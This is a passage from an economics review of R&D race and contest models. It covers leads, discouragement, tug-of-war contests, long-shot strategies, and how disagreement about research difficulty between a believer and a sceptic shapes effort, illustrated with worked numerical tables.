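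In that model, the player learns nothing about its own ability from winning a semifinal. *Success, Learning, and Overconfidence in Elimination Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2026) adds a newcomer whose ability nobody knows, including the newcomer. An early win widens the gap between the newcomer's view of itself and the accurate view if the newcomer was unlikely to be talented, and narrows the gap if the newcomer probably was. Overconfidence can then raise the newcomer's effort in both rounds and its true chance of winning. In both models, however, a semifinal winner starts the final with no lead, whereas in a research race, progress in one stage may put a firm ahead in the next.

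## How do leads, leapfrogging and discouragement work when beliefs are shared?

Unlike in a memoryless race, when research progress accumulates, one rival can build a lead and the other has to decide whether to chase or give up. In most models the laggard works less than the leader, which economists call the *discouragement effect*. Its strength depends mainly on how easily the laggard could become the favourite. The rivals in these models agree on every hazard rate, so any difference in their effort comes from their positions.

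### How a tiny head start can end a race

Fudenberg and colleagues study two firms whose hazard rates rise with the time each has spent on research. A firm either works at a fixed pace or leaves for good. One firm alone would make a profit, but if both stayed until the discovery, each would expect a loss. Under these assumptions, a firm that starts even one day earlier drives the other out immediately, which is an extreme case of *pre-emption*.

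The argument works backwards from late in the race. Once a firm has enough experience, it expects to profit from then on even if its rival never leaves, because the discovery will probably come soon enough to cover the remaining costs. The early starter reaches that level first, and its rival can then do nothing to make it leave. The late starter would still lose money by continuing, so it has to quit. Both firms can foresee this from the beginning, so the late starter quits at once rather than spend money on a race it must later abandon.

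The late starter quits because it can never become the favourite, even though discovery is random and a one-day deficit in experience leaves the two firms with almost equal chances of winning. Fudenberg and colleagues use *leapfrogging* to mean passing the leader in accumulated knowledge, so a firm that trails all the way and wins by luck has not leapfrogged.

The result requires a race in which only one firm can profit by staying to the end. If both could, the laggard would stay. It also requires that firms cannot bind themselves in advance. A late starter that could commit to continuing whatever happened might frighten the early starter into leaving, but without a binding commitment its threat to continue is not credible.

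Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found something similar in a race to a finishing line. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects its behaviour only in the first stage, if at all.

### Two ways back into the race

A firm that is behind has a reason to continue if one lucky success could put it in front. Fudenberg and colleagues add a preliminary invention that each firm must make before it can start work on the patentable design. A firm that trails in this first stage can still finish it first.

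In this illustration, the patent is worth 100, the discount rate is 5%, and the hazard is constant within each stage. The first stage costs 14 a year and has a hazard of 0.3. The second costs 20 a year and has a hazard of 0.5. A firm alone in the second stage expects to earn 54.5, and a firm that shares the stage with a rival expects 28.6.

Once one firm has made the preliminary invention, the other has a hazard of 0.3 a year of reaching a position worth 28.6. That chance is worth 8.6 a year but costs 14 a year to pursue, so the second firm quits and the leader gets the whole 54.5. Before either firm has made the preliminary invention, each one's chance of being first is worth 16.4 a year, which is more than the cost of 14, so both compete. Each expects to earn 3.6 from the race. If neither ever quit, each would expect to lose 3.5.

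If experience raises the hazard in the first stage, a late starter may leave immediately, compete for a limited time or stay in throughout, depending on the costs and hazards. Its chance of overtaking falls as the early starter gains experience and becomes harder to drive out.

A delay in learning about a rival's effort also helps a firm that is behind. In another of Fudenberg and colleagues' models, each firm learns how hard its rival worked one period late. A firm can take one step per period cheaply or two steps at more than double the cost, and the first to complete a set number of steps wins the patent. A firm that trails by one step can draw level by taking two steps before the leader notices. If it trails by two or more, it can't catch up this way, so it drops out and the leader slows to one step per period.

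When the gap is one step, both firms choose their moves at random. The laggard would sprint if it knew the leader would go slowly, but it would quit if the leader always sprinted, and the leader's sprinting would then be a waste. For example, if the prize is 10, moving one step costs 1, moving two at once costs 4, and the leader is one step from the end, then the leader goes slowly 80% of the time. The laggard sprints 60% of the time and quits otherwise. It catches up 48% of the time and wins half of those ties, but its expected costs equal its expected winnings.

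A bigger prize prolongs the contest between level firms and makes a firm one step behind more willing to compete, but it does not bring back a firm two steps behind. As the delay in the news shrinks, the original result returns, and firms compete only when they are level. In this model, secrecy about current effort keeps a close follower in the race.

### The tug-of-war

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, made each step of the race random. In their main model, each battle between the players moves the gap between them by one step, and the first player to get a set number of steps ahead wins the prize. This is a *tug-of-war*, because a win for one side cancels an earlier win for the other. They showed that the leader works harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap closes. The same holds under certain conditions in a related two-dimensional race.

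Konrad (2010), in *Dynamic Contests*, gives a simple example of why position matters so much. Two players race to a fixed number of battle wins, and each battle is a Tullock contest. Player A needs one more win and player B needs two. If B wins the next battle, the players are level with one battle left, and each expects a quarter of the prize, net of its effort. A therefore has three times as much at stake in the next battle as B, because winning it gets A the whole prize instead of a quarter, while it gets B a quarter instead of nothing.

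In equilibrium, A's effort is 0.141 of the prize and B's is 0.047, so A wins this battle three times in four. Their combined effort is 0.188, compared with 0.5 in a final battle that the rivals enter level.

Discouragement in lopsided positions makes the first battle more valuable. If both players need two wins, the winner of the first battle moves to a position worth 0.67 of the prize and the loser to one worth 0.016. Each player is therefore fighting for about two thirds of the prize in the first battle, although neither can win the prize before the second.

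The tug-of-war is harder to solve, and Harris and Vickers described its equilibrium only in part. Karagözoğlu, Sağlam and Turan (2020), in *Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War*, solved a version in which each battle is a Tullock contest, effort x costs x²/2, and players don't discount the future. The next table applies their equations to an example in which the prize is 1 and a player needs a lead of three to win. A player's stake is its expected payoff after winning the next battle minus its expected payoff after losing it.

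| Leader's lead | Leader's stake | Laggard's stake | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Combined effort | Leader's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (level) | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.335 | 0.335 | 0.671 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.231 | 0.368 | 0.234 | 0.603 | 76% |
| 2 | 0.474 | 0.076 | 0.311 | 0.125 | 0.436 | 93% |

Being level is worth only 0.245 to each player, despite an even chance of winning a prize of 1, because competing from there takes so much effort. A player one step behind is working to get back to being level, while the leader is working to avoid that and would reach a position worth 0.816 with another win.

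Karagözoğlu and colleagues prove that the players' combined effort falls as either player gets closer to victory. The leader's own effort, however, can rise at first. In this example, it peaks at a lead of one step, where the leader has the most to gain from pulling away, and then falls.

### Does the laggard ever give up?

In the model of Karagözoğlu and colleagues, the laggard works less the further it falls behind, but it never stops. Luck affects every battle, so even a small effort can succeed, and the lead sometimes changes hands.

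Removing the luck makes discouragement much stronger. *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2005) assumes that whoever exerts more effort wins the battle for certain. Players then fight seriously in at most two neighbouring positions. If the players are identical and start level, the winner of the first battle takes the prize unopposed. The loser has no reason to draw level again, because the effort of fighting there would offset everything it could expect to gain.

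A rival who falls far behind is also unlikely to catch up when the finish is distant. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies battles decided partly by chance and lets the lead required for victory grow without limit. As the gap widens, the leader's chance of winning each further battle approaches certainty, even when many battles remain. Total effort always falls short of the prize's value by at least a fixed fraction of that value.

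Deng and colleagues attribute this to the lasting effect of early wins. In a tug-of-war only the net number of wins counts, so an early win keeps its full value until the rival cancels it. If the prize instead goes to the first player to win a given number of battles in a row, one defeat wipes out a lead of any size. As the required number grows, total effort comes arbitrarily close to the full value of the prize. Both players also keep competing in a tug-of-war that sometimes resets to level at random. Events that erase leads can therefore make a race more intense.

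*From tug-of-war to Brownian Boost* (Hammond, 2025) analyses a continuous tug-of-war on an endless line, where a player wins only if the marker eventually drifts away for good in that player's direction. Even without a finish line, the players spend heavily around one point, which Hammond calls the battlefield, and much less elsewhere. No feature of the line determines where the battlefield lies, but for a given battlefield, how hard each player fights depends on the distance from it.

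These equilibria are fragile, again because of discouragement. In the continuous game, the kind Hammond studies does not exist if one player values victory even slightly more than the other, and in step-by-step versions it exists only if the difference is small. A player who expects to be outspent everywhere gains nothing by spending, so the rival can then win by spending almost nothing.

The laggard has a stronger reason to fight if defeat brings a loss beyond missing the prize. Konrad reports McAfee's result for battles without luck in which losing hurts more than winning helps. A player one step from defeat then has more at stake than a player one step from victory. The leader therefore gains nothing by pushing its rival to that point, and both sides may stay near the middle indefinitely without making any effort. Karagözoğlu and colleagues note that Agastya and McAfee later found a second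 equilibrium, in which effort tends to rise as either side approaches victory.

### When the laggard works harder

Doraszelski reverses the usual pattern by letting a firm's stock of knowledge from past research add to its hazard rate. With quadratic costs, the firm's best effort is

λ(V − W) + m

where W is the value of still being in the race and m is the value of one more unit of knowledge. A firm with a large stock may succeed even if it does little today, so its W is high and it gains less by winning now. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect. It leads the firm to scale back as its knowledge grows, and the follower eventually works harder than the leader.

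A simplified example isolates the effect of a lead on effort by holding each firm's stock of knowledge fixed. In the pay-as-you-go race with V = 1, r = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, a firm whose knowledge adds 0.3 to its hazard exerts effort of 0.209, while its rival exerts 0.408. The leader still wins about two thirds of the time because its knowledge more than offsets its lower effort.

If the firms instead split the same knowledge equally, each exerts an effort of 0.304. Their combined yearly spending is 0.093, compared with 0.105 when one firm has all the knowledge. Doraszelski similarly finds in the full model that spending is not necessarily highest when the firms are level.

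The reversal does not always hold. If knowledge has increasing returns, so that each addition helps more than the last, the follower may work less than the leader early in the race. Also, when its rival's knowledge grows, a firm works harder only if its own stock of knowledge is large enough. Otherwise it eases off.

Doraszelski gives Intel as an example of a firm that tried to catch up with a rival. After Transmeta unveiled a low-power chip in 2000, Intel promised a processor that would match the chip's power consumption the next year and technology that would overtake it a year or two later. In the genome race, Celera started as the underdog and finished a draft sequence ahead of the public project.

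Hörner reaches a related conclusion for firms that go on innovating forever. A firm far enough ahead invests to put its lead out of reach, while a firm that is behind invests to regain the lead and to stop its rival from pulling too far ahead. Effort can drop between these positions. *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016) suggests that this is because a firm with a moderate lead has no urgent need to defend it and is not yet close to discouraging its rival. In laboratory versions of such endless races, however, *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) found that investment was highest when rivals were close.

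### Long shots

A laggard can also change the kind of research it does. In *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023), each player chooses between steady progress and a risky move. Only the current leader can make the winning breakthrough, and a player that stops paying the running cost leaves the race for good.

The laggard always gambles before it quits, even if the risky move yields far less progress on average than the safe one. If both players advance steadily, the gap never closes, so the laggard cannot win. A gamble might put it in front, and if the gamble fails, the laggard can limit its losses by leaving. For example, a laggard two steps behind might have a move with a one-in-four chance of gaining three steps on the leader and a three-in-four chance of losing two. On average the move widens the gap by three quarters of a step, but it is the laggard's only way to take the lead.

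A leader chooses the safe move if the risky one has a lower average return. If the risky move's average return is moderately higher, the leader gambles too, but only when the laggard is so close to quitting that a lucky jump by the leader could drive it out of the race. If the return is high enough, both players always gamble.

More valuable prizes and lower running costs keep the laggard in the race at larger gaps. As the leader's rate of success increases, the largest gap the laggard will tolerate first rises and then falls, because a faster rate makes the race more profitable but leaves the laggard less time to catch up. If the risky move is no longer random, the laggard leaves as soon as it falls behind, as in Fudenberg and colleagues' race.

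Andrews gives a different reason for trying long shots. The conventional approach costs more the further a firm falls behind, because it has to master everything the leader already knows. An unconventional approach has a lower chance of success at any given level of effort, but its cost does not depend on the gap. One success with either approach puts the follower ahead. Once the gap is large enough, the follower switches to the unconventional approach, and further growth in the gap no longer discourages it.

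Andrews's example is the search for materials that conduct electricity without resistance at higher temperatures. In the 1980s most researchers favoured organic compounds. Two scientists at an IBM laboratory in Zurich, neither an expert in those compounds, tried a class of minerals called perovskites instead and broke the temperature record.

Cheaper long shots can also reduce effort in a close race. In Andrews's simulations, both firms work less when the gap is small, because the follower has less to lose by falling further behind, and the leader gains less by pulling away if the follower will keep working hard from far behind.

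### Why patience can favour the leader

A lower discount rate can affect one rival more than the other. *Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth* (Liu, Mian and Sufi, 2019) studies two firms on a technological ladder. In its simplest example, the firms together earn a profit of 1 a year. They split it equally when they are level, and otherwise the leader takes it all. A lead of two steps is permanent.

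Write v₁ for the value of being one step ahead, v₀ for being level and v₋₁ for being one step behind, and let x be the hazard of moving up one step, which costs x²/2 a year. A permanent leader is worth 1/r, and a permanent laggard is worth nothing. The other values satisfy

r·v₁ = 1 − x₁²/2 + x₁(1/r − v₁) + x₋₁(v₀ − v₁)

r·v₀ = ½ − x₀²/2 + x₀(v₁ − v₀) + x₀(v₋₁ − v₀)

r·v₋₁ = −x₋₁²/2 + x₋₁(v₀ − v₋₁) + x₁(0 − v₋₁)

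Each line combines this year's profit, the cost of effort, the chance of moving up and the chance that the rival does. A firm's optimal effort equals its gain from the next step, so the leader exerts 1/r − v₁ and the laggard v₀ − v₋₁. Liu and colleagues prove that a fall in r raises the leader's effort by more than the laggard's, and that the difference between them grows without limit as r approaches zero.

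Solving the three equations gives the following efforts when the firms are one step apart.

| Discount rate | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.75 | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 7.59 | 3.84 | 3.75 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 38.1 | 19.1 | 19.0 | 2.0 |

At a discount rate of 5%, permanent leadership is worth 20, but two level firms together expect only 9.6 because they spend so much competing for it. The laggard has to go through that contest to get ahead, while the leader can avoid it with one more success. A lower rate makes permanent leadership more valuable and the contest more expensive. Patience lowered effort in the pay-as-you-go race with a fixed prize, but here the prize is a stream of profits worth 1/r, so patience makes it larger.

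However, the ratio in the last column hardly changes. Both firms' efforts grow roughly in proportion to 1/r, so the difference between them widens in this small example mostly because both efforts are larger.

The full model has a stronger result. The ladder has no top, the model does not assume that any lead is permanent, and technology leaks to the laggard at a fixed rate. To keep the mathematics manageable, Liu and colleagues make the cost of effort proportional to effort, up to a limit. When the gap is small, both firms invest. At larger gaps the laggard stops, but the leader continues so that it is less likely to be drawn back into close competition. At very large gaps the leader also stops, because another step would add little security.

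As the discount rate approaches zero, the average laggard stops investing. Productivity growth then falls, because laggards advance only when knowledge leaks to them and leaders stop investing once their lead is large enough. This result depends on laggards having to catch up one step at a time. If they could leapfrog the leader, they could avoid the costly neck-and-neck competition that discourages them from investing.

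### The models compared

Most of the disagreement between these models comes from what each assumes about the laggard's route to the front.

| Model | Who works harder | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and colleagues, one stage | Leader; the laggard quits at once | The race has room for one firm, and the laggard can never become the favourite |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, two stages or delayed news | Both may compete while close | One success or an unseen sprint can erase the lead |
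| Harris and Vickers, tug-of-war | Leader | The leader has more at stake at the next step |
| Konrad and Kovenock, no luck in battles | Nobody, outside one or two positions | A return to level would cost the laggard all it could gain |
| Hörner, endless race | Depends on the gap | Firms invest to secure a large lead or to stop a rival from escaping |
| Doraszelski, accumulated knowledge | Eventually the laggard | The leader's past research can win the race without much new effort |
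| Liu, risky moves | Same running cost for both, but the laggard gambles | Steady progress never closes the gap, and quitting limits the loss |
| Andrews, two research methods | The laggard keeps trying from far behind | The cost of a long shot does not rise with the gap |
| Liu and colleagues, low discount rate | Leader, over at least as many gaps as the laggard | The laggard must pass through a costly level fight |

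## Does disagreement widen or narrow the gap between leader and laggard?

Disagreement about difficulty makes a lead safer if the leader is a believer and less safe if the leader is a sceptic. In the worked race below, a believer one step ahead of a sceptic wins about 99% of the time, but a sceptic one step ahead of a believer wins only about 53% of the time. If the rivals start level, the believer nearly always takes the first lead, so disagreement usually widens the gap.

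### A race of two steps

Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, added an intermediate step to Lee and Wilde's pay-as-you-go race. A firm must first achieve a research result that earns nothing by itself, then a second, equally difficult success that wins the prize. Each firm learns immediately when the other completes the first step. Grossman and Shapiro proved that the leader works harder than the follower, and that both work harder if the follower draws level.

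Their two firms agree about everything. No published model appears to solve such a race for rivals who openly disagree about λ, so the numbers in this section come from worked examples. As before, V = 1, r = 0.05, and effort x costs x²/2 a year. The believer puts λ at 0.5 and the sceptic puts it at 0.1. Each knows the other's estimate but keeps its own.

We solve the race backwards. Once both players have completed the first step, they are level and in the one-step race solved earlier. The next table shows what that race is worth to each player, using that player's own estimate of λ.

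| Value of the level race | Against a believer | Against a sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| To a believer | 0.281 | 0.425 |
| To a sceptic | 0.057 | 0.073 |

Now suppose that only one player has completed the first step. Write L for the value of the race to the leader, F for its value to the follower, and W for the value of the level race, with a subscript showing whose estimate it is. Then

r·L = −x_L²/2 + λ_L·x_L(1 − L) + λ_L·x_F(W_L − L)

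r·F = −x_F²/2 + λ_F·x_F(W_F − F) − λ_F·x_L·F

The leader wins the prize with its next success, while the follower's next success only ties the race. As in the one-step race, each player applies its own λ to both players' efforts.

Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, studies the same two-step race with shared beliefs and quadratic costs, and finds that a player's effort is proportional to its gain from the next success. Here the multiplier is the player's own λ:

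x_L = λ_L(1 − L)

x_F = λ_F(W_F − F)

Substituting these into the value equations gives the two best responses:

x_L = √(A² + 2λ_L(A − W_L·x_F)) − A, where A = x_F + r/λ_L

x_F = √(B² + 2λ_F·W_F·B) − B, where B = x_L + r/λ_F

The follower's formula is the best response from the one-step race, with the value of drawing level in place of the prize.

When the sceptic leads and starts at an effort of 0.092, the level it would choose with no rival, the believer's best response is 0.152. The sceptic's best response to that is still 0.092, so neither rival changes its effort further.

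When the sceptic leads, it supplies 38% of the total effort, so it has a 38% chance of achieving the next success and winning at once. Otherwise, the believer draws level, and the sceptic then wins a quarter of the time. The sceptic's overall chance of winning is 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.25, or about 53%.

| Who is racing | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader makes the next success | Leader wins the race |
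|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two believers | 0.265 | 0.121 | 69% | 84% |
| Two sceptics | 0.092 | 0.007 | 93% | 96% |
| Believer ahead of sceptic | 0.233 | 0.006 | 98% | 99% |
| Sceptic ahead of believer | 0.092 | 0.152 | 38% | 53% |

The true λ does not affect these odds, because it cancels out at each step as it does in the one-step race, but it does affect how long the race lasts. With the sceptic ahead, the race takes another 11 years on average if λ is 0.5 and another 57 years if it is 0.1, and the sceptic wins 53% of the time in both cases.

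### Why the follower can outwork the leader

Grossman and Shapiro's proof compares what each player would gain from its next success. The leader would gain more, and with a shared λ the player with more to gain always exerts more effort. When the sceptic is ahead of the believer, the leader still has more to gain, since the sceptic would gain 0.92 by winning now and the believer would gain 0.30 by drawing level. But the believer thinks effort is five times as productive as the sceptic thinks it is, so the believer exerts more effort even though its gain is about a third as large.

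The follower outworks the leader only when the disagreement is fairly large. If the believer's estimate of λ stays at 0.5, the sceptic's must be below about 0.18. A sceptical leader who thinks λ is 0.2 still works slightly harder than the follower and wins 69% of the time. One who thinks λ is 0.02 wins only 18% of the time, even though it is one step from victory. Patience makes little difference. At a discount rate of 1%, the original sceptic still wins 53% of the time when it leads, compared with 98% for the believer when it leads.

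The leader's doubt also encourages the follower. A believer exerts 26% more effort when trailing a sceptic than when trailing another believer, because drawing level with a weak competitor is worth more. When the believer catches up, both players still work harder, as in Grossman and Shapiro's race. The believer nearly doubles its effort to 0.287, while the sceptic's rises only from 0.092 to 0.094.

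A sceptic that is behind hardly competes, because it expects two long waits before it could collect the prize, and even a level race is worth only 6% of the prize to it. If it also had to pay a fixed running cost, as in Grossman and Shapiro's model, it would quit even if that cost were only 0.002% of the prize per year.

The believer's lead is therefore safe mostly because the follower is a sceptic. A sceptic who leads another sceptic wins 96% of the time, only slightly less often than the believer's 99%.

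However, a laggard can work harder than the leader even when the two share the same beliefs, so its extra effort does not prove disagreement. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, find equilibria in which this happens. They also find that competition tends to move towards positions where the firms' joint payoff is higher. The worked race fits this pattern if each player's payoff is measured by its own estimate. The two payoffs add up to 0.20 when the sceptic leads, 0.48 when the players are level and 0.53 when the believer leads.

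### Who gets ahead in the first place?

The same method gives each player's effort at the start, when neither has completed a step. The believer exerts 0.154 and the sceptic 0.008, so the believer completes a step first 95% of the time. It wins the whole race 97% of the time, compared with 75% in the one-step race. The extra step hurts the sceptic, who has to discount the prize over a second long wait.

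A sceptic therefore seldom gains a lead over a believer from a level start. It could still be ahead because of work it did for another purpose, or because its rival became a believer only recently. Such a lead makes the sceptic only a slight favourite, but it is valuable because the sceptic's chance of winning from a level start would have been just 3%.

Kocourek proves that, with shared beliefs, a player who has not completed the first step reduces its effort when its rival completes it. In the worked race, however, the believer's effort falls by less than 1%, from 0.154 to 0.152, when the sceptic completes the first step. The sceptic is then a more dangerous rival, but still doesn't try very hard.

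*The Impact of Optimism on the Order and Timing of Entry* (Whalley and Zhang, 2019) models two firms that are choosing when to enter a market and hold different fixed beliefs about how fast demand will grow. The optimist can enter first even if the realist has lower costs and higher revenues, provided that the realist's advantage is not too large. If the realist went first, the optimist would follow early and cut short the realist's monopoly. The realist therefore has less reason to go first, and the optimist can wait until just before the realist would enter. As a result, the optimist often enters later than it would if both firms were realists, much as a believer in a one-step race eases off against a sceptic.

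The closest published counterpart to a sceptical leader is probably the procrastinating leader in *Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2024). The leader needs one more breakthrough before a fixed deadline, and the chaser needs two. The leader is present-biased, meaning that it gives immediate costs too much weight relative to later rewards. It puts off working until some date before the deadline, while a chaser with no success gives up after a certain date. Chen and Liu compare this leader to Nokia, which reacted slowly to smartphones while protecting its established products.

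Pressure from a competitor may be enough to make a leader who is putting off work start sooner, but it has little effect on one who doubts that the work will succeed soon. Chen and Liu's procrastinator starts work earlier if it learns that the chaser has drawn level. The sceptic in the worked race barely reacts, because it thinks its rival is also far from the final breakthrough.

### When the leader would sell its lead

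A leader can also close the gap by licensing its intermediate result to the follower. Grossman and Shapiro point out that this can benefit both firms if the follower gains more from drawing level than the leader loses. The next table applies their test to the worked race, using each firm's own estimate of λ to calculate its gain or loss.

| Who is racing | Leader's loss from sharing | Follower's gain | Is a deal possible? |
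|---|---|---|---|
| Two believers | 0.190 | 0.241 | Yes |
| Two sceptics | 0.011 | 0.072 | Yes |
| Believer ahead of sceptic | 0.110 | 0.056 | No |
| Sceptic ahead of believer | 0.022 | 0.304 | Yes |

Disagreement rules out a sale by the believer and makes a sale by the sceptic very attractive. A sceptic who is ahead would accept any fee above 2.2% of the prize, while the believer would pay up to 30%. Both know the sale would reduce the sceptic's chance of winning from 53% to 25%, but the sceptic doesn't much mind because it thinks the prize is decades away.

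If the believer is right about λ, the sceptic badly underestimates the value of the lead it is selling. At a λ of 0.5, the sceptic would lose 14% of the prize on average by giving up the lead, more than six times its own estimate. Trade can therefore move technology from the sceptic to the believer but not back, and after a sale the believer is three times as likely to win as the sceptic.

Grossman and Shapiro add that licensing intensifies the rest of the race, since both firms work harder when they are level. Here, total effort would rise from 0.244 to 0.382. The prospect of a later sale would also change how hard the firms work at the start, but this calculation leaves that out.

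### If coming second brings a loss

In the one-step race, a loss from coming second made every player work harder. It might also make laggards fight back. Gelder (2014), in *From Custer to Thermopylae*, finds such "last stand" behaviour in contests with several stages. The laggard fights to avoid the loss, and the leader defends its lead if the laggard threatens it. Neck-and-neck races are common when the loss is large relative to the prize.

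The next table repeats the two-step race with a loss of D = 1 to whoever comes second.

| Who is racing | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader wins the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two believers | 0.371 | 0.200 | 82% |
| Two sceptics | 0.092 | 0.007 | 96% |
| Believer ahead of sceptic | 0.232 | 0 | 100% |
| Sceptic ahead of believer | 0.103 | 0.219 | 49% |

A believer who is behind makes a last stand. It raises its effort by two thirds against another believer, from 0.121 to 0.200, and by 44% against a sceptic. Against the sceptic, the increase is enough to make the believer a very slight favourite.

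A sceptic who trails a believer, by contrast, stops work completely, because it expects to be worse off if it catches up. If it does nothing, it expects a loss of 0.32, since it thinks defeat is probably a long way off and discounts it heavily. If it drew level, the believer would raise its effort from 0.232 to 0.418, and the sceptic would have to work much harder as well, so it would expect a loss of 0.36.

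If the sceptic fears coming second and its rival does not, the sceptic's chance of winning when it is ahead rises from 53% to 58%. When it is behind, its effort still falls, from 0.006 to 0.004, so fear of defeat does not help a sceptical laggard in this race. The fear could raise its effort much only after it had caught up, and it no longer wants to catch up.

### If the laggard can copy

Copying brings the players level again, and in a level race the believer wins 75% of the time. If the follower could copy the first step immediately and at no cost, a believer in the lead would have a 75% chance of winning instead of 99%, and a sceptic in the lead would have a 25% chance instead of 53%.

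Slower copying has a weaker effect. Suppose both sides agree that the leader's result leaks to the follower at a rate of 0.2 a year, or after five years on average. A believer behind a sceptic then cuts its effort from 0.152 to 0.066, because it can wait for the leak instead of doing the work. A sceptic behind a believer cuts its effort from 0.006 to 0.002.

The odds now depend on the true λ, because a harder problem leaves more time for the leak. A sceptic in front wins 37% of the time if λ is 0.5 and 28% if it is 0.1. For a believer in front, the figures are 85% and 78%. The leak thus narrows a believer's lead and makes a leading sceptic likely to lose, even though the follower works less whichever type leads.

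These figures assume that the winner still takes the whole prize. In *Patents, imitation and licensing in an asymmetric dynamic R&D race*, Fershtman and Markovich (2009) allow firms to copy every step of a six-step race, including the last, so that both end up selling the product. If the firms are equally good at every step, each waits for the other to do the work, and in one example neither invests at all. If one firm is better at the early steps and the other at the late ones, each does the part it is good at. In an example of this case, the firms spend less than a third of what they would if copying were impossible, but the race takes nearly eight years instead of just over three.

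In Fershtman and Markovich's model, the firms have different costs but the same beliefs. If a believer and a sceptic could copy everything from each other, the believer might do most of the work, because it expects a quicker return, while the sceptic waits to copy the results. That would leave no lasting gap between them, but nobody seems to have worked out the equilibrium for this case.

### If the breakthrough comes on its own clock

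In the earlier clock-race example, the simple effort rule gives an effort of 0.59bV for a believer who thinks μ is 0.5 and 0.125bV for a sceptic who thinks it is 0.05, whoever is ahead. The believer therefore widens the gap if it is ahead and narrows it if it is behind.

Leads in that example fade by 30% a year, so the gap settles with the believer about 1.5bV ahead. If the sceptic starts with a lead of the same size, the believer overtakes it after 2.3 years. The breakthrough has a 69% chance of arriving before then if μ is really 0.5, but only an 11% chance if it is really 0.05. The sceptic's lead is therefore more likely to last until the breakthrough if the sceptic is wrong about how soon it will come. If leads grow quickly instead of fading, the sceptic may invest more than the believer, which would reverse the effect on the gap.

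The simple rule leaves out discouragement, which can be strong when a race has a time limit. In *To Fight or to Give Up?*, two players compete until a fixed deadline, when the one with the higher performance wins. Their effort is high when they are tied but collapses soon after one takes the lead.

A laggard who believes the clock rate is high thinks that work done now is likely to be rewarded soon, but that little time remains to catch up. A laggard who expects a long wait sees more time to catch up but less reason to hurry. No published solution appears to show which effect is stronger when the players disagree about μ.

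### Longer races and changes of mind

Races with many steps are also unsolved when the rivals disagree about λ. Going from one step to two raised the believer's chance of winning from 75% to 97%, which suggests that more steps would favour it even more. In a tug-of-war, however, players can also lose ground, unlike in the two-step race. Solutions that assume shared beliefs may not apply when the rivals disagree. Hammond's equilibria, for example, break down when one player values victory slightly more than the other, and players who disagree about λ also disagree about what their positions are worth.

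The assumption that neither player changes its mind matters most when the sceptic leads, because the sceptic has just succeeded at something it thought was hard. If that success made it a full believer, the two would agree, and its chance of winning this race would rise from 53% to 84%. If a believer led and its success converted the sceptical follower, the believer's chance would fall from 99% to 84%.

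## Can the disagreement last, and does better information help?

Years of failed research slowly narrow a disagreement about λ, but an early success can widen it. Whether better information helps depends on who gets it and on whether the rivals can watch each other. In a model by Awaya and Krishna, each firm gains from better information, but the less-informed firm wins more often.

### What failure does to the two beliefs

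In the races above, each player held a single number for λ and never changed it. A player who is unsure of λ has a range of possible values in mind, and every unit of effort that fails makes the high values less likely. A gamma distribution with parameters a and b is a convenient way to describe such a player, and Moscarini and Squintani use it in their own example. Its mean is a/b at the start, and after X units of fruitless effort by both sides the mean is

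a / (b + X)

The parameter a acts like a number of past successes, and b like the effort they took. With a = 1, a believer with a mean of 0.5 reasons as if it had seen one success in two units of effort, while a sceptic with a mean of 0.1 reasons as if it had taken ten units.

| Fruitless effort, X | Believer's estimate | Sceptic's estimate | Chance the believer gave to so much failure | Chance the sceptic gave to it | Time taken |
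|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | – | – | – |
| 2 units | 0.25 | 0.083 | 50% | 83% | 6 years |
| 10 units | 0.083 | 0.05 | 17% | 50% | 53 years |

The last column is an illustration based on the pay-as-you-go race with V = 1 and r = 0.05. It assumes that each player works at every moment as though its current estimate were final.

Failure lowers the believer's optimism faster, because two failed units of research count for more against the believer's record of two than against the sceptic's record of ten. But as players lose optimism they do less research, and so collect less of the evidence that would correct them. Combined effort falls from 0.382 to 0.267 after two failed units and to 0.127 after ten. After six years, the believer is still three times as optimistic as the sceptic.

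How long the disagreement lasts also depends on how firmly each side holds its view. A believer with a = 10 and b = 20 has the same mean of 0.5, but ten failed units lower it only to 0.33. If an open-minded believer (a = 1, b = 2) faces a stubborn sceptic (a = 10, b = 100), the believer becomes more pessimistic than the sceptic after about nine failed units.

A believer certain that λ is 0.5 would have put the chance of ten failed units at less than 1%. The fixed estimates in the earlier examples are therefore a fair approximation for the first several years of a race but a poor one after several decades.

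Success has the opposite effect. It adds one to a, so with a = 1 the first success doubles both estimates, from 0.5 to 1 for the believer and from 0.1 to 0.2 for the sceptic. The believer's estimate is still five times the sceptic's, but the gap between them has doubled. If a race has several steps of similar difficulty, early progress may therefore leave the rivals further apart.

### Effort as the failures mount

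Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, find that firms unsure of the hazard rate grow more pessimistic as time passes without success, cut their research and may leave the race. For a given belief about the hazard rate, each firm tends to put in more effort when it has more rivals. But failures also accumulate faster with more rivals, which makes firms pessimistic sooner, so the effect of rivalry over the whole race is ambiguous.

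Hussain, in *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, studies a case in which the breakthrough is either impossible or has a known λ. Each firm's effort then equals the effort it would exert if it were sure of eventual success, multiplied by the probability it currently assigns to success being possible.

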